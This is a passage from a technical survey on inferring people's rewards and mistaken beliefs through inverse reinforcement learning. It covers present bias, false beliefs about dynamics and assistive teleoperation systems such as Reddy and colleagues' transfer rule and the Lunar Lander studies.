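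A rush before a deadline does not prove present bias, however. Someone with time-consistent preferences may wait for a convenient day and accept a less convenient one as the deadline approaches. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that if the analyst does not know how the net benefit of finishing varies from day to day, some pattern of variation will fit the completion dates whether or not the person is assumed to be present-biased. Any estimate of present bias therefore depends on the assumed distribution of that variation. Analysts usually assume the same extreme-value distribution that produces the noisy-rational formula, so a wrong noise model can distort the estimates of both the bias and the reward.

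Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, asked people online how many tasks they would do. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks when the work was for the same day than when it was for a later day, but had predicted a reduction of only 10%. They were therefore partially naive, meaning that they foresaw some of their present bias but not all of it. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* also found partial naivety, among students with costly tasks to finish by a deadline. Evans and colleagues' model has no partially naive type, although a learner could add one by letting the planner expect a milder bias than she has.

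Some of what looks like hyperbolic discounting comes from difficulty with arithmetic. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value delayed payments, such as 50 dollars in twelve months, and immediate payments, such as 50 dollars reduced by 4% twelve times. The second kind of question involves no waiting and has a correct answer. People still undervalued payments that had been reduced a few times and overvalued those that had been reduced many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to these answers gave a present-bias factor of 0.85. A learner that fitted $k$ to such choices might wrongly predict the same impatience outside a doughnut shop, where there is nothing to calculate.

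Enke and colleagues found that one design avoids this confusion. The researcher offers the same pair of payments twice, the second time with an equal delay added to both, and checks whether the choice changes.

People may also change their plans because they have learned something new. The walker who meant to go to the café may have seen that it was raining. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, analyse studies in which people choose in advance and then choose again after receiving new information. For a common class of preferences, such data rule out consistency only if people always reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options, which seldom happens. Inconsistency is easier to establish when the researcher can measure preferences in money.

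### Is impatience a mistake?

The models can represent impatience without showing that it is an error. If the hungry walker's morning view is the one that counts, a helper that corrects for her myopia overrules her. This objection is hardest to answer when a person has a low but constant discount factor. Such a person makes plans and keeps to them, so her behaviour contains no sign of a mistake.

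A hyperbolic planner disagrees with herself over time, but this does not show that her patient view is the right one. In the blog post *Time consistency and stationarity*, a philosopher is "not entirely convinced" that such disagreement is irrational. Skalse and Abate argue that when preferences change over time, there is no single sense in which one policy is better than another. In their gym example, it is therefore unclear whether the best policy is to exercise or go home.

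One reply is that people regret their impatience. Regret after the event is weak evidence by itself, because by then the pleasure is over and only the harm remains. Evans and colleagues' example of a smoker who regrets each cigarette is stronger, because he wishes to quit before, during and after smoking it.

Better evidence comes from people who accept a disadvantage to restrict their own later choices. The sophisticated walker takes two extra steps to avoid a doughnut shop, which would be pointless if she endorsed the choice she expects to make there. The students in the deadline experiment also showed strong demand for self-imposed deadlines. However, Enke and colleagues cite research suggesting that confusion can also produce an apparent demand for commitment.

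Low demand for commitment is weak evidence against present bias, since a naive planner sees no need to bind herself. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports a field experiment in which few borrowers chose a structured repayment plan, although structure benefited even those who would not choose it. Widespread naive present bias would explain both findings. But a survey measure of present bias did not predict who chose the plan, and the benefits did not follow the pattern expected under naivety. Because the survey measure relied on hypothetical questions, the experiment neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

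The remaining reply relies on the person's own considered judgement. Enke and colleagues asked people to choose between payments and to say how likely it was that their choices were not the best ones by their own preferences. Those who were confident in their choices discounted almost exponentially, and the hyperbolic pattern came mostly from people who doubted their answers. So for choices about money, much of the pattern looks like error by people's own standards. This conclusion is harder to apply to choices like eating a doughnut, where someone can be quite sure of what she wants and want something else an hour later.

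A helper could ask the walker which breakfast she prefers, once in the evening, when neither is within reach, and again after she has eaten. If she prefers the café both times, the helper has good reason to order from it even though she usually stops at the stall. If she says both times that a roll at the door is all she wants, the helper has no grounds for treating her impatience as a bias.

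## Modelling false beliefs about how actions work

A person's internal dynamics are her beliefs about what each action will do. If these differ from the real transition probabilities, she can plan sensibly and still choose badly. A learner that assumes she knows the real probabilities will then infer the wrong reward. It is easier to show that these beliefs are wrong than that her impatience is a mistake, because anyone can compare what she expects with what happens.

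### A shortcut over wet rocks

Suppose the walker is going to a viewpoint, which is worth 10 to her. A shortcut crosses some wet rocks. If she falls, it costs her 20 and she doesn't reach the viewpoint. The safe path always gets her there but takes longer, so that trip is worth 8. The real chance of falling is 30%, but she believes it is 5%. She therefore values the shortcut at

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-20) = 8.5$$

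With $\beta$ = 2, she takes it 73% of the time. At the real odds, it is worth only 1.

Now a learner observes her choices. It has the real odds and every reward except $F$, the value she puts on a fall, and it assumes that she knows the odds too. Her choices then imply that 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × $F$ = 8.5, which gives $F$ = +5, so the learner infers that she likes falling. If the viewpoint were closed and staying at home were worth nothing, a helper that relied on this estimate would choose a fall on the rocks for her over staying at home.

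Changing $\beta$ does not turn the fall back into a loss. She takes the shortcut more often than not, and in the noisy-rational model this can happen only if the shortcut is worth more than 8, which requires $F$ to be above 3.33. For an assumed $\beta$, the learner infers

$$\hat{F} = 3.33 + \frac{3.33}{\beta}$$

which is positive for every $\beta$ above zero. If the learner insists that a fall is a loss, the best it can do is set $\beta$ to zero and treat her choices as random.

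She values falling 30 less than arriving. When she decides, she multiplies this gap by 0.05, the chance of falling she believes in, but the learner divides by 0.3, the real chance, so it infers a gap of only 5. If the real chance were 10% and she still believed 5%, the learner would infer a gap of 15 and a fall worth −5. An analyst who watched her at two crossings that she wrongly thought equally safe would therefore get two different values for the same fall, a sign that something was wrong. A single crossing gives no such sign, because a woman who knew the odds and valued a fall at +5 would make exactly the same choices.

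### Overconfidence and optimism

Chan and colleagues give formulas for two common kinds of false belief. Under an illusion of control, a person thinks that an action has its most likely result more reliably than it does:

$$P^{n}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)^n}{\sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s,a)^n}$$

At $n$ = 1 her beliefs are accurate. As $n$ rises above 1, she acts more and more as if nothing were random. Below 1, she acts as if results were more random than they are, and at $n$ = 0 she thinks every possible result is equally likely.

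An optimist instead overestimates the probability of results that she would like:

$$P^{\omega}(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; P(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\!\big(\omega\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,]\big)$$

Here $\omega$ = 0 gives accurate beliefs and negative values describe a pessimist.

Either formula can produce the walker's belief about the rocks, with $n$ ≈ 3.5 or $\omega$ ≈ 0.07. But with these settings, the two formulas predict different beliefs elsewhere.

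| Real chance of a fall | Cost of a fall | Believed chance, illusion of control | Believed chance, optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 40 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 20 | 80% | 16% |

The illusion of control makes her too pessimistic when a fall is the more likely result, because she then expects to fall almost every time. Optimism makes her beliefs depend on the rewards and penalties. If the penalty for a fall were 40 instead of 20, she would think a fall so unlikely that she would value the shortcut at 9.4, up from 8.5. A learner that measured an optimist's beliefs in one task could therefore not reuse them unchanged in another. This may be why fitting $\beta$ did not help with the optimists in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, where their best $\beta$ varied from one reward to the next.

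A learner can benefit from an optimist's mistakes if it models them correctly. At some places next to a hole on Chan and colleagues' icy grid, a perfect planner steers away from the hole whichever of the two rewards is larger, so the learner can't tell from her move which one she prefers. An optimist ignores the hole and heads for the larger reward. In the randomly generated MDPs, a learner that knew the demonstrator's bias and its strength inferred the reward better from strong optimists than from perfect planners, and optimism helped more than any other bias in the comparison.

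That result has caveats. At the strength that worked best, $\omega$ = 3.16, the demonstrator on the grid treats falling into a hole as practically impossible, which is far beyond ordinary optimism. The second most informative bias was the illusion-of-control formula with $n$ = 0.1. This setting is the opposite of an illusion of control, because the demonstrator thinks her actions hardly affect which of the possible results she gets. The learner also had to know the bias. However, Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

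### Forgetting about inertia

Some false beliefs concern physics. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a 1981 study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green, in which people's judgements about projectiles were closer to Aristotelian ideas of impetus than to Newton's laws. People tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

Reddy and colleagues built a simple task around this mistake. A simulated user moves a dot to a target inside a square one unit wide, using four arrow keys. Each press changes the dot's velocity by 0.01 per step, and the dot keeps moving after the user lets go. The user believes that the dot moves by 0.01 with each press and then stops.

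Suppose the target is 0.25 to the right. The user holds the right key until the dot has passed the target, which takes eight steps. By then the dot is moving at 0.08 per step. The user switches to the left key, but the dot takes another eight steps to stop, at 0.64. An expert who wanted to stop at 0.64 as quickly as possible would have pressed the same sixteen keys. A learner that assumes the user understands inertia could therefore put the target at 0.64, more than twice as far away as it is.

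### When the goal is known

If choices depend on both the reward and a person's beliefs, a researcher can set the reward and infer which beliefs would make the observed behaviour sensible. The researcher can then assume the same beliefs in tasks where the reward is unknown.

Neuroscientists used the first half of this idea to study brain–machine interfaces, in which an animal moves a cursor with its brain activity alone. The experimenters write the rule that turns brain activity into movement, so they know the real dynamics exactly. In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) estimated what a monkey believed about this rule from its attempts to reach known targets. The estimated beliefs differed from the real rule and explained the monkey's neural commands significantly better than the real rule did.

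A larger study followed, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, in which Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) recorded two rhesus monkeys. The cursor followed the rule

$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + B\,u_t + b$$

where $x_t$ is the cursor's position and velocity, $u_t$ is the recorded brain activity, and the experimenters chose $A$, $B$ and $b$. The monkeys saw the cursor with a delay of 100 to 133 milliseconds, so they had to predict where it was now. Golub and colleagues looked for a second set of values for $A$, $B$ and $b$, representing the monkey's beliefs, under which its commands would send the cursor straight from where it thought the cursor was to the target.

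The mismatch between the two sets explained about 65% of the monkeys' movement errors. The monkeys were skilled and reached nearly every target, usually within a second, so an observer might easily have attributed their remaining errors to noise. The estimate depends on the assumption that a monkey aims straight at the target. If a monkey habitually aimed to one side, the method would count that habit as a false belief.

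Anna Rafferty and colleagues applied a similar idea to education. According to Reddy and colleagues, Rafferty's group inferred students' misconceptions from their actions in settings such as educational games, and used the results to give personalized hints. The method chooses from a fixed list of candidate misconceptions, so it cannot find one that is not on the list.

### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

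Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, tried to do without a known goal. Their approach, SERD, has three unknowns: the reward $R$, the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics $P_A$, and the real dynamics $P$. It chooses all three to maximise

$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi_{R,P_A}(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

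The first term measures how well the reward and the beliefs explain her choices, and the second measures how well the real dynamics explain what happened next.

Herman and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from less data. An expert rarely visits bad places, so recordings of her contain few examples of what happens there. But her choices reveal some of the missing information. If she takes a long way round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross.

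They tested this on grids made from satellite images. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, and the simulated traveller preferred roads and wanted to reach a goal. SERD estimated the dynamics more accurately than methods that used only the observed moves, and its combined model predicted the traveller better on both the original map and a new one. SERD also needed far fewer demonstrations.

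In this test, however, the traveller's beliefs were correct, and the learner assumed so. That assumption lets the learner infer the terrain from the traveller's choices, but it would mislead a learner watching the walker at the rocks. If the learner knew that the penalty for a fall was 20 but had seen few crossings, it would treat her preference for the shortcut as evidence that the rocks were safe. Herman and colleagues' framework can represent false beliefs, but their experiments did not test whether it can infer them.

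### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues returned to the setting where the person's goals are known. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, can handle continuous movement and does not need a list of candidate beliefs. It assumes that the person follows the soft Bellman equation exactly, except that she uses her internal dynamics $T$ instead of the real ones.

The usual way to learn dynamics is to record what each action led to. This gives the real dynamics and not the person's beliefs, because nobody can record the result she expected. The method infers those expectations from her actions:

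1. The researchers give her several training tasks with known rewards $R_1, R_2, \dots$ and record what she does in each.
2. For each task $i$, the learner sets up a separate function $Q_i$, because an action's value depends on the goal.
3. All the tasks share a single model of her beliefs, $T$, because her understanding of the controls should not depend on where she is going.
4. The learner adjusts every $Q_i$ and $T$ together so that the $Q_i$ explain her actions and are also consistent with $T$.

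The fourth step uses the Bellman error, which measures how far $Q_i$ is from the values that someone with reward $R_i$ and beliefs $T$ would compute:

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

The learner then minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} -\log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

where $D_i$ contains her recorded actions in task $i$. The first part rewards a good fit to those actions. Without the second part, the learner could choose any $Q_i$ that matched her behaviour, and $T$ would play no role. The penalty, whose weight is $\rho$, forces the learner to find beliefs that would justify those values.

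At the rocks, suppose the learner knows that a fall gives the walker a reward of $-20$ and that $\beta$ is 2. She takes the shortcut 73% of the time, so it must be worth 0.5 more to her than the safe path, or 8.5. If she believes that the chance of falling is $q$, the shortcut is worth $10 - 30q$ to her. Setting this equal to 8.5 gives $q$ = 5%, so the learner infers her belief correctly.

The learner can now use this belief to infer an unknown reward. On days when she carries a camera, she takes the shortcut only 27% of the time. With $q$ = 5%, the learner infers that a fall with the camera has a reward of −40 for her. A learner that used the true probability of 30% would infer a reward of +1.7.

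Continuous tasks have infinitely many states, so the learner cannot check the Bellman error everywhere. Reddy and colleagues check it at a sample of states and actions from random play, and assume that the person expects each action to have one definite result. In the dot task, they used 49 targets, with 1,000 demonstrations for each. The method correctly found that the simulated user believed the dot had no inertia and that the keys set its velocity directly.

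### Why one training task is not enough

With a single task, many beliefs can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the learner can assume that the person expects every action to take her straight to the target. All actions then look equally good to her, so whatever she does seems reasonable.

The same problem appears in the rocks example if she might also find the tide in and have to go home, which is worth 0. She would value the shortcut at 8.5 whether she expected a 5% chance of falling and no tide, or a 15% chance of the tide and no falls. A second training task can separate these beliefs if the learner is given the penalty for a fall in that task. If the penalty is 40, she would take the shortcut 27% of the time if she expected falls, but still 73% of the time if she expected the tide.

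Larger problems have far more possible beliefs to tell apart. Reddy and colleagues' main test used a seven-by-seven grid with four moves. One task gives three independent choice frequencies for each of the 49 squares, or 147 in all, but an unrestricted table of beliefs about where each move leads from each square has 9,408 free entries.

Their second remedy is to limit what the person can believe. The action-intent prior assumes that she misunderstands which action does what, but expects only results that some available action could really produce:

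$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} P(s' \mid s,a')\, f(a' \mid s,a)$$

Here $a$ is the action she takes, and $f$ gives the probability that she expects it to do what $a'$ really does. For example, she might press "left" expecting to move down. On the grid, this reduces the number of unknowns from 9,408 to 588.

The prior suits a person who has mixed up the controls, but not the walker, because her options are really worth 1 and 8, and no mixture of them is worth the 8.5 she expects from the shortcut. In the grid tests, the prior helped when the simulated user had confused the moves in the same way on every square, but it helped only sometimes when the confusion differed from square to square. More training tasks improved the estimated beliefs.

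### Recovering a reward from scrambled controls

The most important test for IRL used the same grid. Reddy and colleagues simulated a user whose moves were scrambled in the same way everywhere, so that going left might move the user down. The user planned well based on a false belief about how the moves worked, and so kept going the wrong way. The learner had to infer a separate reward for each square. The researchers scored the inferred rewards by using them to plan under the real dynamics and measuring how much true reward the plan collected.

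Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew the controls, failed to learn useful rewards. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when the researchers first estimated the user's beliefs about the controls by inverse soft Q-learning and gave it those estimates. A version of SERD that estimated the reward and the user's beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

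Reddy and colleagues relate SERD's poor result to the proof that behaviour alone cannot be split uniquely into a reward and a planner. A user who wants to reach the top corner and understands the controls can behave just like one who wants to reach the bottom corner and thinks the controls are upside down. The two-stage method had an advantage because it was also given data on the user pursuing known goals. The comparison therefore reflects the value of that extra information more than the difference between the two algorithms. Reddy and colleagues' own method can in principle run without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn.

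The test also favoured the method because the simulated user had exactly the kind of false belief the method is designed to infer, and no other bias. A study in which 12 people flew a simulated lunar lander tested the method on real misunderstandings, but it measured how well the learned beliefs helped people land, not whether the learner could recover an unknown reward.

### What tennis players think of their serves

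Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They point to professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game, so analysts can treat the reward as known and estimate the beliefs instead.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether elite men serve to the receiver's left, to his right or at his body. The server has beliefs about how likely each kind of serve is to land in and how likely he is to win the rally if it does. Both chances can depend on the score and on where he served before. The researchers estimated these chances from the results of recorded serves. They compared them with the beliefs that would explain the server's choices, using models in which he chooses the best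 direction given what he believes.

In all ten pairings that Anderson and colleagues studied most closely, the players' choices were significantly worse than the best response to the real chances. The researchers estimate that Rafael Nadal could have won about 92% of his service games against Novak Djokovic instead of 71%, provided Djokovic did not adapt. The gain is so large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. For example, a server who wins 55% of points wins about 62% of games. The researchers attribute the lost games mainly to false beliefs rather than poor planning, because a server who knew the real chances but thought only about the current point would get almost the whole improvement.

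The beliefs inferred from a player's serves depend on how far ahead the analyst assumes the player plans. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. The beliefs needed to explain his serves imply that he would win only 64% if he planned for the whole game, but 81% if he thought only about the current point. The whole-game model makes him look far too pessimistic because it uses beliefs to explain choices that may come from short-sighted planning. By a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, the one-point model was best for four of the ten pairings, the single-serve model for three, and the whole-game model for one. For the other two, a purely statistical description of the serves was better than all three models.

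Two features of the models make the estimated beliefs hard to take literally. Each model uses a single set of probabilities to explain both the server's choices and the results of his serves, so the real results bias the estimated beliefs towards the truth. The models also allow very little noise, so they can explain a server who varies his direction only if he thinks the directions are about equally good. A player who varied his serve to stop the receiver learning his habits would therefore look like one who misjudged his serves. Anderson and colleagues do not advise players to adopt the calculated best response, because a receiver would eventually notice it.

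In tennis, too, the analyst has to assume a lot even though the reward is known. Without restrictions, Anderson and colleagues would have needed 4,536 parameters per pairing to describe the serves and their results. They had about 1,000 to 2,400 serves per pairing, so they used a simpler description with 32 parameters for the probabilities.

### Beliefs that change, and beliefs that are too complicated

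The walker in the example keeps believing that her chance of falling is 5% when it is really 30%, but a real person would notice the error. Suppose she learns the true odds halfway through the training period and then stops using the shortcut. Over the whole period she takes it about 37% of the time, and a learner that fits a single belief would estimate that she puts her chance of falling at 7.6%. She never held that belief, and it is far from the 30% she believes by the end.

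Reddy and colleagues also assume that beliefs stay fixed. They consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it awkward, but it would not suit a beginner. Research on movement offers a way to relax the assumption. *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models* treats a person's beliefs about a new control device as a set of numbers that change in response to her errors. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle estimate both her initial beliefs and how fast she learns, though this would add further unknowns.

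Even fixed beliefs are hard to estimate if they are complicated. Reddy and colleagues used at most seven or eight numbers to describe a person's beliefs about the dynamics in their continuous tasks, and they say that larger models would need better ways to rule out implausible beliefs. So few numbers may be enough for the physics of a simple game, but they would hardly describe what a driver expects other drivers to do. Banerjee and colleagues' attention model is a more compact way to describe drivers who overlook things, because a few attention weights determine all their false beliefs about the road.

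The method also assumes that someone already knows the real dynamics or can learn them separately. The learner doesn't need them to infer that the walker values avoiding a fall with the camera at 40, because that calculation uses only her belief. But it does need them to advise her on whether to take the shortcut. If it adopted her 5% as the real chance, it would have her preferences right but still give her bad advice on most ordinary days.

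Finally, Reddy and colleagues note that a person may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. Her choices would be the same as if she believed the simplified version, so a learner could infer her reward in the same way. But the difference matters when a helper decides what to do. Telling the walker that she falls on 30% of crossings would help if she thought the figure was 5%, but not if she already knew the true figure and left it out of her plans.

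## Helping a remote operator who misjudges the machine

An assistant that knows what a person expects her actions to do can sometimes help her without working out what she wants. Reddy and colleagues apply this idea to teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance, for example by steering a robot arm with a joystick while watching a video feed. Engineers have built such machines since Ray Goertz's remote manipulator of 1949, but they are still hard to control. Operator errors were the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, according to a review cited in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022).

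Shared autonomy divides control between the operator and an automated assistant. The assistant typically infers the operator's goal from her first commands and then helps her reach it. Inferring the goal is a small IRL problem, so an assistant with the wrong model of the operator can infer the wrong goal.

### A thruster stronger than the operator thinks

Suppose an operator is flying a small craft towards one of two landing pads. The near pad requires a sideways speed of 2 metres per second and the far pad requires 4. Her thruster's three settings change the speed by 2, 4 and 6, but she believes they change it by 1, 2 and 3.

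She wants the near pad, so from rest she chooses medium, expecting a speed of 2. If the assistant carries out the command literally, the craft reaches 4. She sees that it is too fast and tries to reduce the speed by 2 with a medium burst in the other direction, but the burst reduces it by 4 and stops the craft. If she keeps correcting like this, the craft will alternate between 0 and 4 and never hold the speed she wants.

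An assistant that treats her errors as noise does worse. The right setting is medium for the far pad and low for the near pad. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on the two pads, uses the noisy-rational model with $\beta$ = 1, and counts each metre per second of error as a loss of 1. After one medium burst, it assigns the far pad a probability of 88% and starts helping her get there.

### Carrying out the result she expected

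Reddy and colleagues' transfer rule uses the operator's internal dynamics $T$, which they learn beforehand from her attempts at known tasks. When she gives a command $a^h$ in state $s$, the assistant works out which next state she expects. It then carries out the action whose real outcome is closest to that state:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a^h)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a')\big)$$

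Here $P$ is the real dynamics. If both predictions have Gaussian uncertainty of the same size, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted states, so the assistant picks the action whose real outcome is nearest to the one the operator expects.

| Her command, from rest | Speed she expects | Speed it would really give | What the assistant carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
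| Low | 1 | 2 | Nothing or low (a tie) |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | Low |
| High | 3 | 6 | Low or medium (a tie) |

When she chooses medium, the assistant fires a low burst and the craft reaches 2, as she expected. The ties arise because no real setting gives a speed of 1 or 3, and the assistant can correct only to speeds the machine can produce.

The rule contains no reward, so the assistant does not need to know that there are two pads, and it would help her equally well if she decided to hover. The rule also avoids the problem of separating her goals from her beliefs on a new task. But the assistant carries out her plan whether or not the plan is good. If she heads for an unsafe pad because it is closer, the assistant will help her reach it.

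The rule also works only while her beliefs stay the same. If she learned the thruster's true strength and chose medium because she wanted a speed of 4, the assistant would give her 2. She may be less likely to learn this while the assistant is running, because the craft then behaves roughly as she expects. But she would presumably be no better prepared to fly it without help.

In simulation, the rule helped the user who ignored inertia in Reddy and colleagues' dot task. The user usually went straight to the target, instead of swinging back and forth around it or leaving the square as happened without help.

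### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested the rule on 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The players used two side thrusters and a main engine to land between two flags, which could be at any of nine sites. They had 9 to 18 practice rounds, then played 45 rounds with help and 45 without.

Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, govern the game's physics. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings and looked for the ones under which the players' unassisted play would have been closest to optimal. Game speed mattered most. The best fit was a game slower than the real one, with weaker forces. This is consistent with how people crashed, which was as though they underestimated gravity. Hong and colleagues saw a similar error in their separate recordings of the game.

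With help, players landed successfully more often ($F(1,11)$ = 109.58) and crashed less often ($F(1,11)$ = 126.33), with $p$ < 0.0001 for both. Reddy and colleagues plot each player's rates but do not state the averages. The $F$ values imply that the average improvement on each measure was about three times the standard deviation of the improvement across players, so nearly everyone probably improved. The players also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

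| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All the differences are significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". Although the assistant replaced some of their commands, players felt that the lander more often did what they intended. Even with help, players tended to disagree with the last row's statement that they hadn't crashed, so crashes were still common.

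Practice is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers counterbalanced the order, so that some players had help first and others second, and any general improvement with practice would have raised both sets of scores. Players who had help first had not yet played without it, so the researchers trained the assistant's model of players on the unassisted play of earlier participants. They later checked that each player's own data led to the same model. The study therefore shows the value of correcting an error that players shared, but does not test whether the method can adapt to individuals.

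The sample is small, but an effect this consistent is hard to attribute to chance. The reason the help worked is less clear. It reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. A slower lander is easier for anyone to fly, whatever they believe about its physics, and the study had no comparison group whose lander was simply slowed down. Someone with accurate beliefs but slow reactions might also play as though the game were slower than it is. In a peer review published by NeurIPS (2018), a reviewer asked whether the errors of Reddy and colleagues' simulated grid user might similarly come from having too little time to choose the right action.

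A pilot who wants to land may not care whether their errors come from slow reactions or a false belief, but the difference matters for IRL. A learner that mistakes slow reactions for a false belief may infer the wrong reward in a task where the person has plenty of time. Another reviewer suggested adding a different objective to the lander experiment, such as hovering, which could have tested whether the learned beliefs help infer a real person's goal in a new task.

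An assistant can also correct commands without a model of the operator's beliefs. Reddy's thesis describes a "copilot" that learns to adjust commands by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a study with four people flying a real quadcopter, all four rated its help with landing on the pad 7 out of 7, but their average rating for its help with pointing the camera was 2.25. This approach avoids assumptions about the bias, but unlike the transfer rule, it needs feedback on how well the task is going.

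### Changing what the operator sees

An operator may understand the controls and still misjudge the machine's current state. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) change the operator's display rather than her commands. Their assistant estimates the true state, predicts what she would believe after seeing each possible display, and chooses the display that brings her belief closest to its own estimate. For example, if she perceives only half of any tilt, it shows her a tilt of 20 degrees when the craft is tilted by 10.

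To learn how the operator perceives things, the assistant asks her after each round what she was trying to do. It then looks for a model of her perception under which her actions make sense given those goals. Like the transfer rule, this method needs known goals only during training.

The researchers tested this on 12 people in another version of Lunar Lander, in which the assistant could change only a tilt indicator. The assistant learned that players underestimated tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt shown, by a different amount for each player. The lander's average tilt fell ($p$ < 0.05). But everyone played ten rounds without help first, to train the assistant, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The researchers reply that performance was fairly constant during those rounds and improved sharply when the help began.

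A driving game provides stronger evidence. The video feed alternated between five live frames and five frozen ones, and people steered as though the frozen picture were current. The assistant replaced the frozen frames with a prediction of the present view. Drivers scored much better with the assistant ($p$ < 0.001), and here the researchers did counterbalance the order. However, they specified the bias in advance. The experiment therefore shows that correcting a known perceptual error can help a lot, but not that the assistant can discover one.

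Changing the display leaves every decision to the operator, which matters if she has reasons the assistant does not know about. But it also shows her a false reading. If she learns to correct for her underestimate, the exaggerated indicator could make her overreact. The method assumes her perception stays fixed, though the researchers report that adapting tended to improve people's performance.

### Inferring intent in 2025 and 2026

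Many recent teleoperation systems focus on identifying which object or task the operator has in mind. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) does this with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. If someone moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, the model can use common-sense knowledge to infer that the pasta is meant for the pot, even if the laptop is closer.

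While the operator steers, the model lists plausible combinations of a skill and an object, such as "pour" and "pot", and uses recent camera images and robot positions to pick one. The system queries the model this way several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers match. If the operator accepts, the robot completes that step by itself.

Thirteen people used the system on three household tasks. They succeeded 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% when they controlled everything themselves. With two older methods, which inferred the target from distance or from the history of commands, they succeeded 40.3% and 45.0% of the time. The comparison with full manual control does not isolate the benefit of inferring intent, because the robot also took over the difficult movements. All participants were able-bodied, although people with motor impairments are among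 the intended users.

If repeated calls agree, the model is interpreting the scene consistently, but it may still have misunderstood the operator. If she misjudges the arm and steers it towards the wrong jar, every call may name that jar. She can reject the suggestion, but then she must keep steering, and the system passes her misjudged commands straight to the robot.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use the operator's gaze as well as the arm's motion. Their assistant keeps a probability $b(g)$ for each candidate item $g$ and updates it by Bayes' rule, with Gaussian noise in both signals. It then chooses the arm's position $p$ to minimise, in simplified form,

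$$\hat{H}\,\|p - p_{\text{op}}\|^2 + (1-\hat{H}) \sum_g b(g)\,\|p - g\|^2$$

where $p_{\text{op}}$ is the position the operator has commanded and $\hat{H}$ is the assistant's uncertainty (entropy), scaled from 0 to 1. With six items and no information, $\hat{H}$ is 1 and the operator has full control. If one item reaches a probability of 90% and the others have 2% each, $\hat{H}$ falls to 0.27, so the inferred goals get a weight of 0.73.

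Twenty people used the system to pick items from a container. They took 4.40 seconds per item on average, compared with 11.22 and 24.70 seconds for two other forms of shared control. The 11.22-second system was given the target in advance but did not help until the arm was close to it. Participants rated this system about as highly as the new one. The study did not include unassisted teleoperation, so it does not show how much the help improves on manual control.

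This design could magnify a systematic steering error. If the operator's misjudgement keeps sending the arm towards the item next to the one she wants, the assistant assigns a higher probability to the wrong item and takes more control from her. Tracking her gaze as well may protect against this, since people usually look at what they want even when they misjudge the arm. Genua and colleagues plan to compare motion alone with motion and gaze.

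*I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to infer the operator's current action and larger task from camera images. The operator approves the inferred task before the robot takes over. In five trials on each of five tasks, operators spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o inferred the task. But the model has no reliable measure of its own confidence. The robot also moves more slowly than a skilled operator, so less steering does not always mean finishing sooner.

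None of these three systems models what the operator believes about the machine. They rely on her to catch mistakes by withholding approval or steering against the assistant. Approval works only if she knows what the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses this by having the robot choose a path that reveals the goal it has inferred. If a tissue and a cup lie in the same direction, for example, the most direct path to the tissue would not show which one the robot is helping her reach.

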